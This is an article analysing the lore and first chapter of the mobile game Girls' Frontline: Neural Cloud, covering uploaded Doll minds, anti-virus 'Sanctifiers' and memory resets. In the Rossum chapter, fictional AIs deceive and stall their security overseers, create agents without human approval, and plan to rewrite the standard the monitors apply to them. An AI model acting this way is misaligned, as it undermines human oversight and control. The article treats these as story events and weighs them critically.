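# Girls' Frontline: Neural Cloud and its digitized minds facing deletion

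## The game and the accident that strands its characters

*Girls' Frontline: Neural Cloud* (少女前线：云图计划) is a mobile strategy game by the Shanghai studio Sunborn and its in-house development group, Mica Team. It is a spin-off of *Girls' Frontline*, the studio's 2016 game about androids who fight for a private military company. Nearly all of *Neural Cloud* takes place inside a computer. Its characters are Dolls, androids that look human and have artificial minds. A research institute uploaded their minds to a cloud server as a test, but an accident cut those minds off from their bodies. The server's anti-virus programs now treat them as malware and try to delete them, and the player leads the survivors.

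A battle puts up to five Dolls on a hexagonal grid, with three more in reserve. The Dolls move, shoot and use most of their skills automatically. The player chooses which Dolls fight and where each one starts, and can trigger a few support skills. The stages are roguelike, meaning that each attempt is a new run along a partly random route, in this case a chain of nodes with fights, shops and chance events. The player loses the upgrades collected along the way when the stage ends. According to TV Tropes, a fan-edited catalogue of storytelling devices, players make lasting progress by strengthening the Dolls and building up their base.

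Players get new Dolls from a gacha, a random draw they pay for with in-game currency, which the studio also sells for money. At the global launch, the chance of drawing a Doll of the highest rarity was 3%, and GamerBraves counted ten such Dolls. In the story, each draw is a search for minds that the accident scattered across the server, and it uses up one search command.

### Release, reception and service

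Sunborn's founder Huang Chong, who works under the pen name Yuzhong, announced the game in May 2020. The first closed test began in October, when GamePress compiled details of the game's combat and base-building. After that test, the developers made characters easier to build up and adjusted the draws. A second test took place in December. Sunborn released the game in mainland China on 23 September 2021 and launched the global version on 21 November 2022. Releases in Taiwan and Japan followed within three days.

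Interest in the game was high before its Chinese release, with about 2 million pre-orders, but it did not last. In its first week the game topped the free chart on Apple's Chinese store and reached twelfth place by revenue, but by 6 October it had dropped out of the top 200 free games. Its player rating on TapTap, a Chinese game store, fell from 9.5 out of 10 during testing to 7 after release. Shortly before the overseas launch, GamerBraves reported 500,000 pre-registrations, and the game went on to top free download charts in South Korea, Taiwan and Japan.

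Few reviewers of the global launch said much about the story, and those who did had mostly seen only its opening. A player reviewing it on QooApp, an Asian app store, called it good "though a tad generic", found the technical vocabulary hard to follow, and thought the characterization suffered because the characters meet only in moments of high stress. TapTap's *Neural Cloud First Impressions* described the story as worth reading, which its writer would not say of many mobile games. GamerBraves' reviewer mainly noticed how much text there was, and liked the button that replaces a scene with a summary. The developers had made the early chapters fairly self-contained so that each could introduce a part of the world, which may explain some of these complaints.

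It is unclear which of the game's regional servers still run in late 2026, and the best evidence is indirect. In June 2026 Sunborn announced that another of its games, *Girls' Frontline: Fire Control*, would close on 26 August. The *Sunborn* page of IOP Wiki, a fan-run reference site for the series, lists this as the first permanent closure of any Sunborn game. *Neural Cloud* as a whole was therefore still in service that summer, though a single region could have closed. Sunborn has not dropped the game either. It included the game in a trading-card collaboration in March 2026, and in April it played the soundtrack at its tenth-anniversary concert, as Inven Global's *'Girls' Frontline' Marks 10th Anniversary, Unveils Two New Titles* reported. It is uncertain whether Sunborn is still writing new chapters for the game itself. The last developer broadcast for the game on the wiki's list dates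 from January 2024, although the story material extends to a crossover of 2025–2026.

### From the war to the upload

Much of the game's background is in a glossary that fills up as the player reads the story. Fans have transcribed it as IOP Wiki's *PNC Worldview*, and the dates below come from there unless another source is cited. In 2030 an explosion at a sealed alien ruin near Shanghai released a contaminant called Collapse Fluid over much of the planet, according to IOP Wiki's *Lore* page. Farmland became scarce, and nations fought the Third World War over land and food from 2045 to 2051. Survivors needed workers for places too dangerous for people, which drove rapid progress in robotics and AI. Dolls became an industry, with models for combat, engineering, housework and entertainment.

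One beneficiary was 42Lab, a research institute for AI and quantum technology. In 2053 it began working closely with IOP, a large Doll manufacturer. That year it also conceived Magrasea, a cloud server that opened to the public in 2057. Companies, governments and individuals rent space on it. The server is divided into sectors, each of which holds one kind of data and looks like a city-state to a mind inside it. Rossum holds 42Lab's AI research. Svarog Heavy Industries owns Cyclopes, which it uses for military and industrial work, and Helios, which it uses for energy experiments. A marine ecologist owns the Copley Sector. The work in each sector is done by Resident Agents, AI programs that have no body outside the server.

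42Lab also built the server's defence, a family of anti-virus AIs called Sanctifiers. Before the release, Sunborn published a set of fictional documents about the setting, and GamePress collected fan translations of them. According to one file, 42Lab wanted a defender that could learn because an AI could write viruses thousands of times faster than a human programmer, leaving human security engineers helpless against it. A chat log from February 2056 follows an engineer who finds hostile processes on the system. They return after each deletion with a new method of attack, and the Sanctifier program adapts and removes them. The engineer remarks that the code resembles 42Lab's own earlier work. The log ends with an unsent message from the director, telling the engineer to go back to work and leave the matter to him. A suspicious reader will conclude that the attack came from inside the institute,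 though nothing in the document confirms it.

Project Neural Cloud began in 2057. A Doll's neural cloud is the data that make up its consciousness. The project's stated purpose was to save money by letting owners back up their Dolls' minds. A Doll whose body was destroyed would then not lose everything it had learned, and Dolls would cost less to make and maintain. A public notice among the documents on GamePress invited owners to lend their Dolls for a test of about two months, with applications closing on 31 May 2058. Dolls had to have undamaged bodies and minds in good order, and those attached to a military organisation were not eligible. 42Lab would bear all the costs and return the Dolls after the test.

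The notice asks owners to provide Dolls but has no provision for a Doll's own agreement. A letter in the same collection from Doctor Persica, a human scientist who works with 42Lab and IOP, is a partial exception. She is lending the project Persicaria, a research Doll built in her own image. Persica writes that they have talked it over and that Persicaria would be happy to go, and she insists that 42Lab keep the Doll safe.

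Some details suggest that cost was not the project's only purpose. A May 2060 addendum in IOP Wiki's glossary records that the project sealed part of Persicaria's memory to avoid interfering with the "evolution process" of her neural cloud. A backup service has no obvious need for minds to evolve. According to TV Tropes, a common thread in the playable Dolls' biographies is that the project recruited Dolls who had outgrown their programming. 42Lab may therefore have been selecting unusual minds to study, but this is an inference from scattered profiles, and the glossary's entry on the project mentions only costs and backups.

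### The Wipe-off Incident

Official trials started in 2060. 42Lab uploaded large numbers of Dolls' minds to a dedicated region, the Neural Cloud Sector, where they were to live during the experiment. The sector was then lost in what the game calls the Wipe-off Incident. Every participating Doll's mind lost its connection to its body, and the minds ended up in unknown places across Magrasea.

The scattering was partly a rescue. Antonina, a Doll from 42Lab's network security department, had very little time to save the others from destruction. She split their minds into pieces small enough to fit in devices called neural cocoons, then sent the cocoons out across the server. A Doll inside a cocoon sleeps deeply and does not show up on any scan. This would explain how the Dolls lasted three years among programs that would have deleted them, and why the danger began when they woke.

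According to the glossary, the technology "was declared a success at the end of 2060", but the entry does not identify who declared it. This is odd because the accident must have happened that same year, since the trials began in 2060 and the Dolls sleep for three years before the rescue begins in 2063. The declaration may have been callous but honest, if the backup technique worked and the loss of the test subjects did not count against it. The pre-release documents suggest something worse. In one of them, a member of the private military company Griffin & Kryuger writes to a superior that the project of two years before "wasn't as successful as we took it to be" and that 42Lab seems to be hiding something. In an attached recording, the speaker apologises for intercepting Griffin's mail and alleges a conspiracy, a sacrificed life and the erasure of Dolls' memories. The Griffin member recommends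 doing nothing, because the company needs 42Lab's technology, and suggests keeping the recording as a bargaining chip.

According to the summary on TV Tropes, the Professor in charge of the project at 42Lab tried to help the Dolls by using an experimental technique to upload his or her own mind after them, and was never heard from again. In 2063 Doctor Persica turns to the Commander, a Griffin officer and the player's character in the main series, who has discovered the incident while looking into Griffin Dolls that originated at 42Lab. Persica digitises the Commander's consciousness and uploads it to Magrasea under the missing Professor's identity, which is useful because the server still recognises the Professor's privileges. Antonina sees through the disguise, concluding that no researcher could command troops so well, but tolerates the impostor because the Exiles plainly benefit.

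The date of this entry is the second oddity. People usually call the game a prequel, and one common summary places its story four years before the main series. But *Girls' Frontline* begins in 2062, when the Commander is a new recruit, so the upload in 2063 comes a year after that beginning. The figure of four years may go back to the call for test Dolls in 2058, which does fall four years before 2062. (The same notice may be why some accounts date the project itself to 2058, a year later than the glossary.)

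The word "prequel" still makes sense because of the Dolls. According to IOP Wiki's *Lore* page, the Commander enters a backup of Magrasea and meets past versions of Dolls from the real world, some of whom later joined Griffin. This fits with another pre-release document, a secret letter offering Griffin a batch of Dolls from the project for testing and suggesting a suitable gun for each. So in 2063 some of these Dolls have counterparts outside Magrasea who carry rifles for Griffin, the Commander's employer. Together with the recording about erased memories, this suggests that 42Lab put the bodies back to work without the minds it had lost, though this too is a reader's reconstruction.

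### Why the Sanctifiers hunt the Dolls

Every agent (AI program) in Magrasea, whether resident, Sanctifier or uploaded Doll, carries a signature, a code containing its basic information. The glossary compares it to an identity card. Sanctifiers rely heavily on signatures to find programs that do not belong. They target real viruses and agents that behave abnormally, and call both Irregular Agents. A Doll thrown out of the Neural Cloud Sector has a signature that does not match the sector where it wakes up. Sanctifiers treat this mismatch as abnormal behaviour and respond with deletion.

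The Dolls have therefore done nothing to deserve deletion. The rule is still reasonable for the server 42Lab thought it was running. Rival companies store confidential data in neighbouring sectors, and a program in the wrong sector is probably a virus or an attempt to steal data. But the rule makes no exception for a legitimate program whose home sector no longer exists, so a Doll cannot correct the mismatch by returning there.

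Humans could presumably settle the matter with one order. Sanctifiers obey human orders without question and pass them down a strict hierarchy, from the Greater Sanctifiers in a hanging tower at the server's hub to the Lesser ones, which have little intelligence and purge what they find. But the incident also cut Magrasea's connection to the physical world, so no new orders arrive and the old ones stay in force. The project plan for the Sanctifiers, in the documents on GamePress, included the ability to repair rather than delete legitimate programs with a light infection, but nothing comparable exists for a displaced Doll, which is not infected at all.

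### The Exiles and the Oasis

The Dolls who gather around the false Professor call themselves the Exiles. They want to find the other missing Dolls, stay supplied and return to the real world. Their base is the Oasis, a new sector that the Professor opens using the project head's privileges. Persicaria is the Professor's chief assistant. Sol, a combat Doll from 42Lab, does much of the fighting, and Croque, an engineer from Svarog, keeps the base running.

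The Oasis survives because of the Sandbox Barrier, a device that stops Sanctifiers from entering a sector. Raising one requires the Professor's clearance, technical support from Doctor Persica, the sector administrator's key, and operand, the basic substance of Magrasea, used as both building material and energy. The Exiles start out short of operand. In the prologue (IOP Wiki's *PNC Story/Standard 0-2/Script*), they have just held off an assault when Persicaria warns that they "barely managed to force a draw" and that the Sanctifiers' numbers keep replenishing. According to the glossary, a fallen Sanctifier is reborn from a store of core data, so the attackers can sustain losses that the Exiles cannot.

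The first chapter therefore begins under a time limit. At the start of IOP Wiki's *PNC Story/Standard 1-1/Script*, the barrier has one hour, 55 minutes and 56 seconds of uptime left, and the Exiles are standing before the wall of the Rossum Sector. By the end of the chapter, in *PNC Story/Standard 1-11/Script*, Croque reports that the operand the Exiles came for has arrived and that the barrier is back at full efficiency, and Rossum has a new administrator.

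## What a Doll's mind is made of and what a reset destroys

The Exiles fight for their barrier with incomplete minds. The glossary on IOP Wiki calls the neural cloud "basically a Doll's 'soul'" and describes it as a collection of modules. One module, the neural core, holds the Doll's basic personality, while neural fragments hold memories and abilities. Each Exile has a core and only some of its fragments, and needs the rest to recover its missing memories and abilities.

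wikiwiki.jp's *専門用語* ("technical terms"), a page on a Japanese fan wiki, prints the glossary in Japanese, Chinese and English. In the English version, a Doll without all her fragments can manage only basic combat and conversation. The Chinese and Japanese versions add that she lacks a complete personality. The English version places personality in the core and memory in the fragments, whereas in the Chinese the core holds only the foundation of a personality, and losing fragments damages her personality as well as her memory.

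The glossary also divides the mind by depth. Most mental activity takes place on the Secondary Level, which contains the modules for perception, movement and data processing. Below it, the Tertiary Level stores the Doll's base code and core data. A Doll whose consciousness sinks to that level can perform only the most basic computation and is in a state close to a coma. The neural core is presumably on the Tertiary Level, but the glossary does not connect the two schemes.

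Other agents see only a projection, an image that the server generates from the Doll's neural data. The projection sometimes includes clothes, objects or pets from the real world, and it becomes more refined as the Doll recovers fragments.

### Saving minds by breaking them up

Antonina had unusual qualifications for the rescue. According to the character files that GamePress collected before release, her model can briefly upload its consciousness into other devices, and she had worked as a senior engineer on the Sanctifiers. 42Lab sent her into the project as "a key piece of insurance" against a risk left unspecified in her file.

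The Dolls lost the use of many memories and abilities when their minds were broken up to fit the neural cocoons, devices of unknown origin, but the data still existed somewhere in Magrasea. In a pre-release story on GamePress, Persicaria reaches a data terminal after the accident and copies the record of every named participant into her own memory, hoping to find them all.

The searches behind the game's random draws turn up fragments as well as cores. According to IOP Wiki's *Doll Info Menu*, a new Doll has one to three stars, and the player raises her to five in half-star steps by spending fragments of her mind and some currency. The first half-star takes five fragments, the last takes 100, and going from one star to five takes 400 in total. A Doll gains her most powerful skill at three stars and new projections at three and a half and four.

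These rewards fit what the glossary says about abilities and appearance, but none of the steps restores a memory. The player unlocks a Doll's personal story by raising her Intimacy, a score that increases when the player takes her into resource stages or gives her presents. Each new story entry also yields a few fragments. The player therefore learns about a Doll's past mostly by raising Intimacy, while reassembling her mind mainly makes her better at fighting.

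The fiction fits the draws less well. According to TV Tropes, the game automatically converts a duplicate Doll into a currency that buys fragments of any Doll the player owns. If this happened in the story, the Exiles would be finding a second copy of a friend's mind and trading it for parts of someone else's. The conversion is probably just a game mechanic with no place in the story.

### The reset rule

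Once the Oasis has a backup of a Doll's neural cloud data, she "will never truly 'die,'" according to IOP Wiki's glossary. If her neural cloud is destroyed, the Exiles can reset it from the backup, but she returns to her "factory settings" without her memories or past experience. Other agents can come back the same way from backups in their own sectors.

An ordinary backup would preserve a Doll's memories up to the day it was made, but the Oasis backup restores her as she was before she had done anything. 42Lab had promised more, and its public notice on GamePress even offered owners storage for memory modules after the test. The glossary does not explain the difference. Perhaps the Oasis lacks the capacity to store whole minds. The writers also had a practical reason for the rule, since defeat would have no lasting effect on the characters if they came back with everything intact.

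One later chapter suggests that memory can survive some kinds of reset. Choco, a confectioner Doll, lands in the Helios Sector in her cocoon and becomes trapped in a loop of resets caused by an unfinished energy project. According to IOP Wiki's summary, another character teaches her to keep her memories across resets by putting Energy Herbs in her chocolates. It is unclear whether the Helios loop works the same way as a neural reset in the Oasis.

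### Croque's offer

The prologue applies the rule almost at once. In stage 0-2, according to IOP Wiki, Sanctifiers have broken through the barrier around the Oasis. Croque wants a small team to cover her while she goes to the edge of the sector and switches the barrier back on. That would cut off the Sanctifiers' reinforcements and let the Exiles deal with the attackers already inside. Persicaria thinks the plan is too dangerous because it divides their forces and the Sanctifiers could wipe out the whole team.

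Croque replies that at worst the squad will die, which "just means a reset" and the loss of their memories, and that saving the Oasis is worth it. Persicaria tells her not to say such things. She says she "can't gamble with your memories as the stakes" and insists there must be another way.

Croque understates what a reset would destroy. According to her file on GamePress, she entered service in July 2056 and worked in the core engineering division of Svarog Heavy Industries, where her projects included a new energy source. If "factory settings" is literal, a reset in 2063 would remove about seven years, three of which she spent asleep. She would probably still be a good engineer, since her makers designed the model for that work, but she would not remember the Oasis or why she had thought it worth saving. The reset she is offering would also erase the rest of the squad's past.

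Persicaria never finds another way. Sol says they can beat anyone with the Professor in command, the player chooses one of three reassuring replies, and Persicaria gives in. She and Sol go with Croque, so she risks her own memories too. The plan works, and Croque helps repair the barrier. She takes resets more seriously in Helios, where, according to IOP Wiki, she decides to complete the energy project and stop the resets. By then she is trapped there herself, so this may show a wish to escape more than a change of mind.

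### Whether Croque would survive

If memory makes the person, a reset kills Croque and creates a successor with her face, trade and temperament. John Locke defended a view of this kind in a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. He held that a person extends only as far back as her consciousness of past thoughts and actions. He imagined a man of his own time who had the same soul as someone who fought at Troy but remembered nothing that person had done, and he thought the two would be different persons. On his view, restoring what the game calls a Doll's "soul" would not be enough to bring Croque back.

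The Exiles are a problem for a strict version of this view, because they woke with large parts of their pasts missing and nobody treats them as new people. Yanny, a sailor Doll who joined the project after an accident and repairs, "seems to be looking for memories of some sort", according to GamePress. The search makes little sense unless the memories are his. But the Exiles kept some memories, and the rest may still exist in fragments, while a reset leaves a Doll with no memories and none to recover.

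If basic personality is what makes a Doll the same person, Croque survives with total amnesia. Persicaria would still be right to object, because losing seven years of memories is a serious harm even to someone who survives it. But a Doll's basic personality seems to come from the factory. According to Sol's file on GamePress, the whole EG 4.0 model has the kind and caring personality that made it popular with scientific expeditions. If every EG 4.0 starts with the same core, basic personality cannot be what makes one of them Sol.

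Betty is an even clearer case. She is a home security Doll whose manufacturer made far too many of her model and sold the surplus very cheaply. Her buyer soon abandoned her. When a kind stranger on the street asks her name, she thinks of a film character with a cat's tail and introduces herself as "Betty da nya", where "nya" is a cat's miaow in Japanese. Her catlike way of speaking, and apparently her name, date from that moment. A factory reset would bring back an ordinary home security Doll who was no more Betty than any other Doll of her model.

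Duplicates pose another problem. If 42Lab did put the Dolls' bodies back to work without their lost minds, as the pre-release documents hint, some Exiles already have something like a reset version of themselves outside Magrasea. The two lead separate lives and have different memories, so they are two individuals even if they share a personality. It is hard to see why a reset Croque should count as the original just because the original is gone. The glossary's claim that a Doll never truly dies therefore applies better to Croque's model than to Croque herself, and Persicaria understands better than Croque what the plan would destroy.

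### Persicaria and Dr Persica

Persicaria was made from the data of two human scientists. According to a 42Lab report from March 2055, in IOP Wiki's glossary, her makers used Dr Persica's biological data and Professor Irida's psychological information. Persicaria resembles Dr Persica, and a pre-release character file on GamePress describes even their thought processes as very similar, but the glossary calls them "two distinct individuals". Nothing in Persicaria's files suggests that she has either scientist's memories.

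The two also behave differently. IOP Wiki's *Persica* describes the human scientist as lazy and slightly neurotic, with a messy laboratory. In IOP Wiki's *Persicaria/Profile*, a researcher goes to Dr Persica's messy office to find some papers and discovers that the Doll has already sorted everything. Both, however, put a lot of sugar in their coffee. Dr Persica gave the Doll the same authority as human researchers, and the staff gradually accepted her as a colleague.

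Someone at the project sealed part of Persicaria's memory, officially because she had human permissions and human biological data. The glossary entry blacks out the name of the person who recorded the decision and does not mention Persicaria's consent. In a private recording for the Professor, she says that even she does not know the full truth.

Her system has a gentler way to repair her mind than a reset, which restores a working mind by erasing everything she has learned. When the system detects a logical contradiction, a special buffer isolates the affected part and rebuilds it in the background while spare data keep the rest of her running. 42Lab equipped her with this buffer because Dolls who study artificial intelligence are studying themselves and can become trapped in circular thinking.

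Persicaria also changes a great deal by choice. IOP Wiki's *Persicaria* describes a later version of her who has asked Antonina to adjust her combat modules so that she can attack with blades instead of healing from a distance, and her projection changes too. Her friends find her more relaxed and decisive, but they never doubt who she is, and she still remembers the friends she has lost. Croque's reset, by contrast, would keep her basic personality but cut her off from everyone she knows. The writers treat Persicaria's change as growth, which suggests they care more about shared history than a fixed personality.

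### The false Professor

Dr Persica uploads the Commander under the missing Professor's identity, but the glossary does not make clear whether the upload moves the Commander's mind or copies it. According to IOP Wiki, the Commander later has to recover from the strain the transfer puts on the brain, which suggests that the same person eventually returns to a body.

At first, the Dolls' experience of damaged memory helps the impostor. In the prologue on IOP Wiki, the player can have the Professor ask what Sanctifiers are, which the head of the project ought to know. Persicaria attributes the question to the Professor having just restarted some combat modules. If the player instead asks to hear everything from the beginning, Croque wonders whether the restart damaged the Professor's neural cloud, and Persicaria assures her that only the memory modules are confused.

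Antonina is harder to fool. In stage 1-11, according to IOP Wiki, she demands to know who the person presented as the Professor is. She doesn't care about the different appearance, since a projection need not match a human's real one, and she admits that the signature and permissions are identical to the real Professor's. She judges the impostor only by skill in battle. She is right, and her method is better than the server's signature check, which rejects harmless Dolls and accepts a stranger with the right code.

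Persicaria does not try to prove her wrong. She says the Exiles "don't believe in the Professor because they're the Professor", but because the Professor saved her, Sol, Croque and many others and gave them a home. She adds that someone who meant them harm would not have waited until now.

The last point is weak, because an enemy who wanted all the Dolls might well wait until they had gathered in one place. The rest is a good reason to trust the impostor, but it doesn't answer Antonina's question or help find the real Professor. Antonina warns that she will be watching, then leaves. Persicaria maintains her position in the private recording on IOP Wiki, telling the Professor that most of the Dolls trust them "regardless of your identity and true purpose".

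The disguise appears again in *My Dearest*, a later *Girls' Frontline* story that survives in a fan transcript. Dr Persica gives the Commander a silver pin containing a forged signature, and Magrasea admits the Commander as a 42Lab professor named Robin. The Doll modelled on Dr Persica, also called Persica in this story, is waiting inside. She knows only that the newcomer is a trusted friend of Dr Persica's, and says that this is enough for her.

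## The first chapter: agents deleted for thinking too well

The Sanctifiers hunt the Exiles for being in the wrong sector. In Rossum, where 42Lab keeps its AI research, they also delete agents who belong there, because these agents' minds have developed beyond a set limit and no human approved their creation. The Exiles encounter this dispute while looking for operand to power their barrier. The sector is apparently named after Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*), which introduced the word "robot", and its administrator, Turing, after the computing pioneer Alan Turing.

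### The scan of T1641

Rossum's firewall is too strong for Persicaria, Sol and the Professor to break, so Persicaria uses her knowledge of how Antonina used to maintain 42Lab's defences to get them through on a sightseeing pass for three. Behind the wall is a futuristic city full of agents. Sol asks several of them for directions, and they all reply "Insufficient Access". One young-looking agent in a small house on a street corner seems much cleverer than the rest. Sol does not dare speak to her, because she thinks a clever agent is more likely to raise the alarm. Sol's reasoning is close to that of the Sanctifiers, since she has nothing against the girl except her intelligence.

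Sanctifiers then march down the street and inspect a line of agents. In the transcript on IOP Wiki, they ask for a signature and access to a data port, and they thank the agent who complies. When they reach a girl with the serial number T1641, her readings exceed the threshold. A Sanctifier reports a "neural cloud anomaly", declares her an Irregular Agent under Clause 14 of the Cleansing Regulations and orders her deletion without anyone asking what she has done. The Professor sends Sol to save her, and T1641 escapes for the time being.

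### Commands, bodies and dampers

T1641 stands out among Rossum's residents. Persicaria tells Sol that Resident Agents operate by their commands alone, and that most lack full agency and intelligence. Every agent has base commands, set at its creation, that dictate its behaviour, and regular commands that assign it tasks later. According to IOP Wiki's glossary, no agent can violate its base commands.

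Sol asks whether that makes the residents just like Dolls. Persicaria replies that Dolls have bodies in the real world and more freedom, while a resident can't leave its sector. If humans order a sector to shut down, any resident that can't migrate in time will vanish with it. She doesn't explain how a resident could migrate, but presumably humans would have to move it. Sol finds this cruel and wonders whether the residents could leave their sector on their own. Persicaria points to what has happened to the Exiles since they lost theirs.

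Sector administrators are Resident Agents too, although Turing, who administers Rossum, has the highest privileges there and can seal off the whole sector. It is less clear whether she outranks the Sanctifiers. Faith, the Intermediate Sanctifier who commands the others in Rossum, has to ask Turing for permission to examine the sector's agents, but Faith's regulations also allow her to detain Turing for obstruction.

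Some agents carry a neural damper, a device that limits the development of their minds to prevent "excessive evolution" and appears as an animal feature. The glossary does not specify how much evolution is excessive or who decides. A damper seems like an obvious compromise for Rossum, since it might have kept T1641 below the threshold and therefore alive, but Faith never suggests one when she argues with Turing. Even with a damper, T1641 would still have lacked human approval. Turing would probably have refused anyway, since her work is to develop AI further and a damper would hold back what she was trying to create.

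### From T01 to T1641

Riko, a trader who helps balance the supply of operand between sectors, explains the background in IOP Wiki's *PNC Story/Standard 1-5/Script*. Turing used to receive messages from humans, and her research caused no trouble. After Magrasea lost contact with humans, she started her own AI evolution programme and soon created T01. Riko describes T01 as the sector's first product that was "surplus to human requirements".

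The Sanctifiers objected that no human had filed an authorisation for T01. They also found that its neural level exceeded both the ability benchmarks for Rossum's agents and the warning levels in their own guidelines. They deleted it, Turing made another agent, and the cycle has continued up to T1641. If the serial numbers have no gaps and Turing began soon after the accident of 2060, she has made about three agents every two days for three years.

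Sol protests that Turing could not have obtained an authorisation after losing contact. "That's not how the Sanctifiers see it," Riko answers. Sol is right that nobody can now meet the requirement, but it isn't absurd, because Turing could have stopped creating new agents until contact returned. If humans want a say in how powerful the server's minds become, they have most reason to want a ban on unapproved ones while they cannot watch the server.

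On the other hand, Rossum exists to develop AI, and agents have to follow their commands. If Turing's orders to advance AI still apply, she and the Sanctifiers are both obeying humans, and only those humans could decide which orders come first. The chapter's opening lines, which describe stagnant rules and "two contradictory parties" forced onto the same side, support this reading. The image of a shared side also suits the chapter's title, "Mobius", since a Möbius strip has only one side.

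Turing is also partly responsible. After hundreds of deletions, she must have known that the next agent would probably be deleted too, and she made it anyway. Sol blames only the Sanctifiers. Riko says the agents did nothing wrong, which is true but does not excuse Turing.

There is little sign that the agents are dangerous. Riko has met some of them and found them "very normal", or perhaps "very pure". Persicaria still worries that Hannah, another of Turing's creations, may have some latent problem. Turing has promised the Exiles operand if they protect Hannah, so they have a stake in believing her harmless. The player can have the Professor argue that the Sanctifiers would not hide any other charge against these agents, or reassure Persicaria that T1641 is "just an ordinary kid" and that Hannah must be the same. The first argument is better, because the Sanctifiers do announce their reasons.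 But a limit on neural level is a precaution against what a mind might do later, and good behaviour so far cannot rule that out.

### Whether T1641 died

In IOP Wiki's *PNC Story/Standard 1-6/Script*, Faith comes to Turing's office with a search warrant from the Sanctifiers' headquarters. Turing agrees to treat it as a top-priority task, then mentions that Rossum is already processing 72 of those, so the warrant will have to wait. Faith cannot understand why Turing keeps obstructing her. She says she is protecting both Rossum and Turing, because Irregular Agents endanger normal ones and could threaten all of Magrasea. She gives no example of harm by any of Turing's agents, but her concern is genuine, since Magrasea does have viruses.

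While the two argue, other Sanctifiers find T1641 again. Faith permits the deletion, blocks Turing's way and tells her to get on with her 72 tasks. T1641 is deleted about an hour after the Exiles first reached Rossum's wall. Turing asks whether T1641 is dead, and Faith corrects her, saying, "Agents do not die." The cleansing has formatted T1641's neural cloud data, and the sector will produce her again when she is needed. Faith offers to show Turing footage of the deletion in case she wants to verify the procedure.

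Faith's reassurance restates the reset rule, with memory loss treated as a technical detail. It works even less well for T1641 than for a Doll, because an accurate copy of her would also exceed the threshold and the Sanctifiers would have to delete it too. A copy with a lower neural level could pass the scan, but it would lack the development that made T1641 unusual. Turing's numbering also suggests that she thinks of each agent as someone new. She has had 1,641 chances to bring back T01 and has given every agent its own number.

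Turing then recalls T1641 saying she did not want to leave her alone, and apologising for not being as good as Hannah. The last words she recalls are "I will complete my mission!" T1641 may have gone out to draw the Sanctifiers away from Hannah. Soon afterwards Turing uses T1641's death for that purpose, insisting to Faith that the only Irregular Agent in Rossum is already gone. If Turing sent T1641 out as a decoy, she is grieving for someone she helped put in danger.

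### The slap

The narration describes Turing's reaction as resentment and hatred unique to human beings and contrary to programming logic. She tells Faith that, if her programming allowed it, she would make an anti-Sanctifier virus and kill them all. Faith slaps her, then stares at her own hand and asks what she is doing. Because Turing had broken no regulation, the system logs a severe warning against Faith, and electricity forces her to one knee. Three such warnings would bring a demotion.

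Turing's restrictions stop her from making the virus, but she can still want to make it, lie, and stall. Faith's restrictions are looser than they first appear. If agents cannot violate base commands, the ban on harming administrators must be an ordinary regulation that the system enforces by punishment.

The slap also shows that the Sanctifiers treat abnormal minds inconsistently. They delete agents for abnormal behaviour, yet Faith receives only a warning for an assault she cannot explain, while T1641 was sentenced to deletion because of a scan reading. Nobody scans Faith to check that the slap was only a lapse, which a defender of the system could call less worrying than a permanently excessive neural level.

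Faith now has better grounds for suspicion. Turing creates unauthorised agents, hides them from inspectors and would like to destroy the server's defences, and a good security program would not ignore this. But the narration presents Turing's hatred as new, and it follows directly from T1641's deletion, so in this case the Sanctifiers' precautions have created a threat that did not exist before.

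### Hiding the agents or changing the standard

Turing hides her agents from the Sanctifiers and tries to get them out. Hannah is waiting in Rossum's Data Center with Antonina, and Turing wants the Exiles to take them both away. When Faith learns that three Irregular Agents are travelling there, Turing puts the sector into self-diagnostic mode, and a huge wall rises between the Exiles and the Sanctifiers firing on them. Turing claims she is only doing virus cleaning of her own. Faith calls this "an excellent reason" but does not believe it. She detains Turing for repeated deception and takes her to the Data Center.

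IOP Wiki's *PNC Story/Standard 1-7/Script* goes back to a conversation before T1641's death, in which Hannah does not want to be sent away. She argues that running away will keep her safe only for a while and leave Turing in the same deadlock. She urges Antonina to reconsider what they call the Rewrite Plan, in which they would use Faith to change the standard Sanctifiers use to decide that an agent is irregular.

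Antonina refuses because the plan would put the Exiles at too great a risk and the conditions for it do not exist yet. Even if they could change Faith's judgement, the change might not reach all the other Sanctifiers. She adds that she has only ever wanted Hannah and T1641 to live, not to remove the whole threat. Faith is already in Turing's office, so there is no time to alter the plan anyway.

Hannah gives way, but tries again when Persicaria arrives. She asks whether it makes sense to send one agent out of Rossum when they could attack the problem at its source. Persicaria will not take the risk, because she has promised Turing to keep Hannah safe.

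Hannah is right about hiding. Turing has tried it for three years and lost more than 1,600 agents, and T1641 dies while Antonina is still trying to arrange an escape. If Hannah leaves and Turing continues her work, the next agent will face the same scan. But Antonina has good reason to doubt that the plan would work. Faith's superiors, the Greater Sanctifiers, could presumably overrule or replace her, in which case the Exiles would have risked their lives to change one inspector's mind.

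None of Antonina's objections defends the standard. One could defend it by pointing out that Hannah would be changing the test she herself fails. A real virus would want to do the same, and the Sanctifiers could hardly tell the difference. Hannah also has no more authority from humans than Turing had when she created T01. But the agents have no legitimate way to challenge the standard, because the humans who could amend it are out of reach and Faith treats every complaint as interference. Hannah's proposal would be much harder to justify if she could appeal to someone.

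### The deaths of Faith and Turing

The argument ends when Faith breaks into the Data Center with Turing as her prisoner. She orders her subordinates to find the agent Turing was hiding and fights the Exiles herself. According to a fan-written summary in IOP Wiki's *Sol/Story*, Faith accidentally kills Turing, which weakens Faith, and Sol then kills her. Sol's injuries keep her out of the next chapter.

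The summary does not explain why Faith was weak, but the most likely reason is the penalty for harming an administrator. A slap was enough to bring her to her knees, so killing Turing would presumably have weakened her far more. If so, the rule protecting administrators contributed to the death of a Sanctifier who had insisted that she never meant to hurt one.

Faith may not be gone for good, since fallen Sanctifiers are reborn from their stored core data, but Hannah says that Faith "died". It is unclear whether a reborn Sanctifier remembers anything.

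Turing does come back, and her return tests what Faith said about agents. In the chapter's last stage, as recorded on IOP Wiki, Hannah tells the Professor that "the new Turing" knows nothing about what is going on, so Hannah cannot leave her behind. Hannah treats the old Turing as lost and the new one as a newcomer who needs looking after, whereas Faith would have said that Turing had merely been reset. Hannah has also inherited the old Turing's permissions, and the new Turing does not get them back.

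Hannah now asks for a Sandbox Barrier around Rossum. The Professor warns her that this would put Rossum in the same position as the Oasis, without the Sanctifiers' protection. Hannah replies that the sector has had no other choice since Faith's death, and hands over the key. Rossum's agents no longer need to hide from the scan, an outcome neither she nor Turing had planned, but Rossum has to deal with real viruses by itself. The standard still applies in every sector without a barrier.

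### Rossum under Hannah

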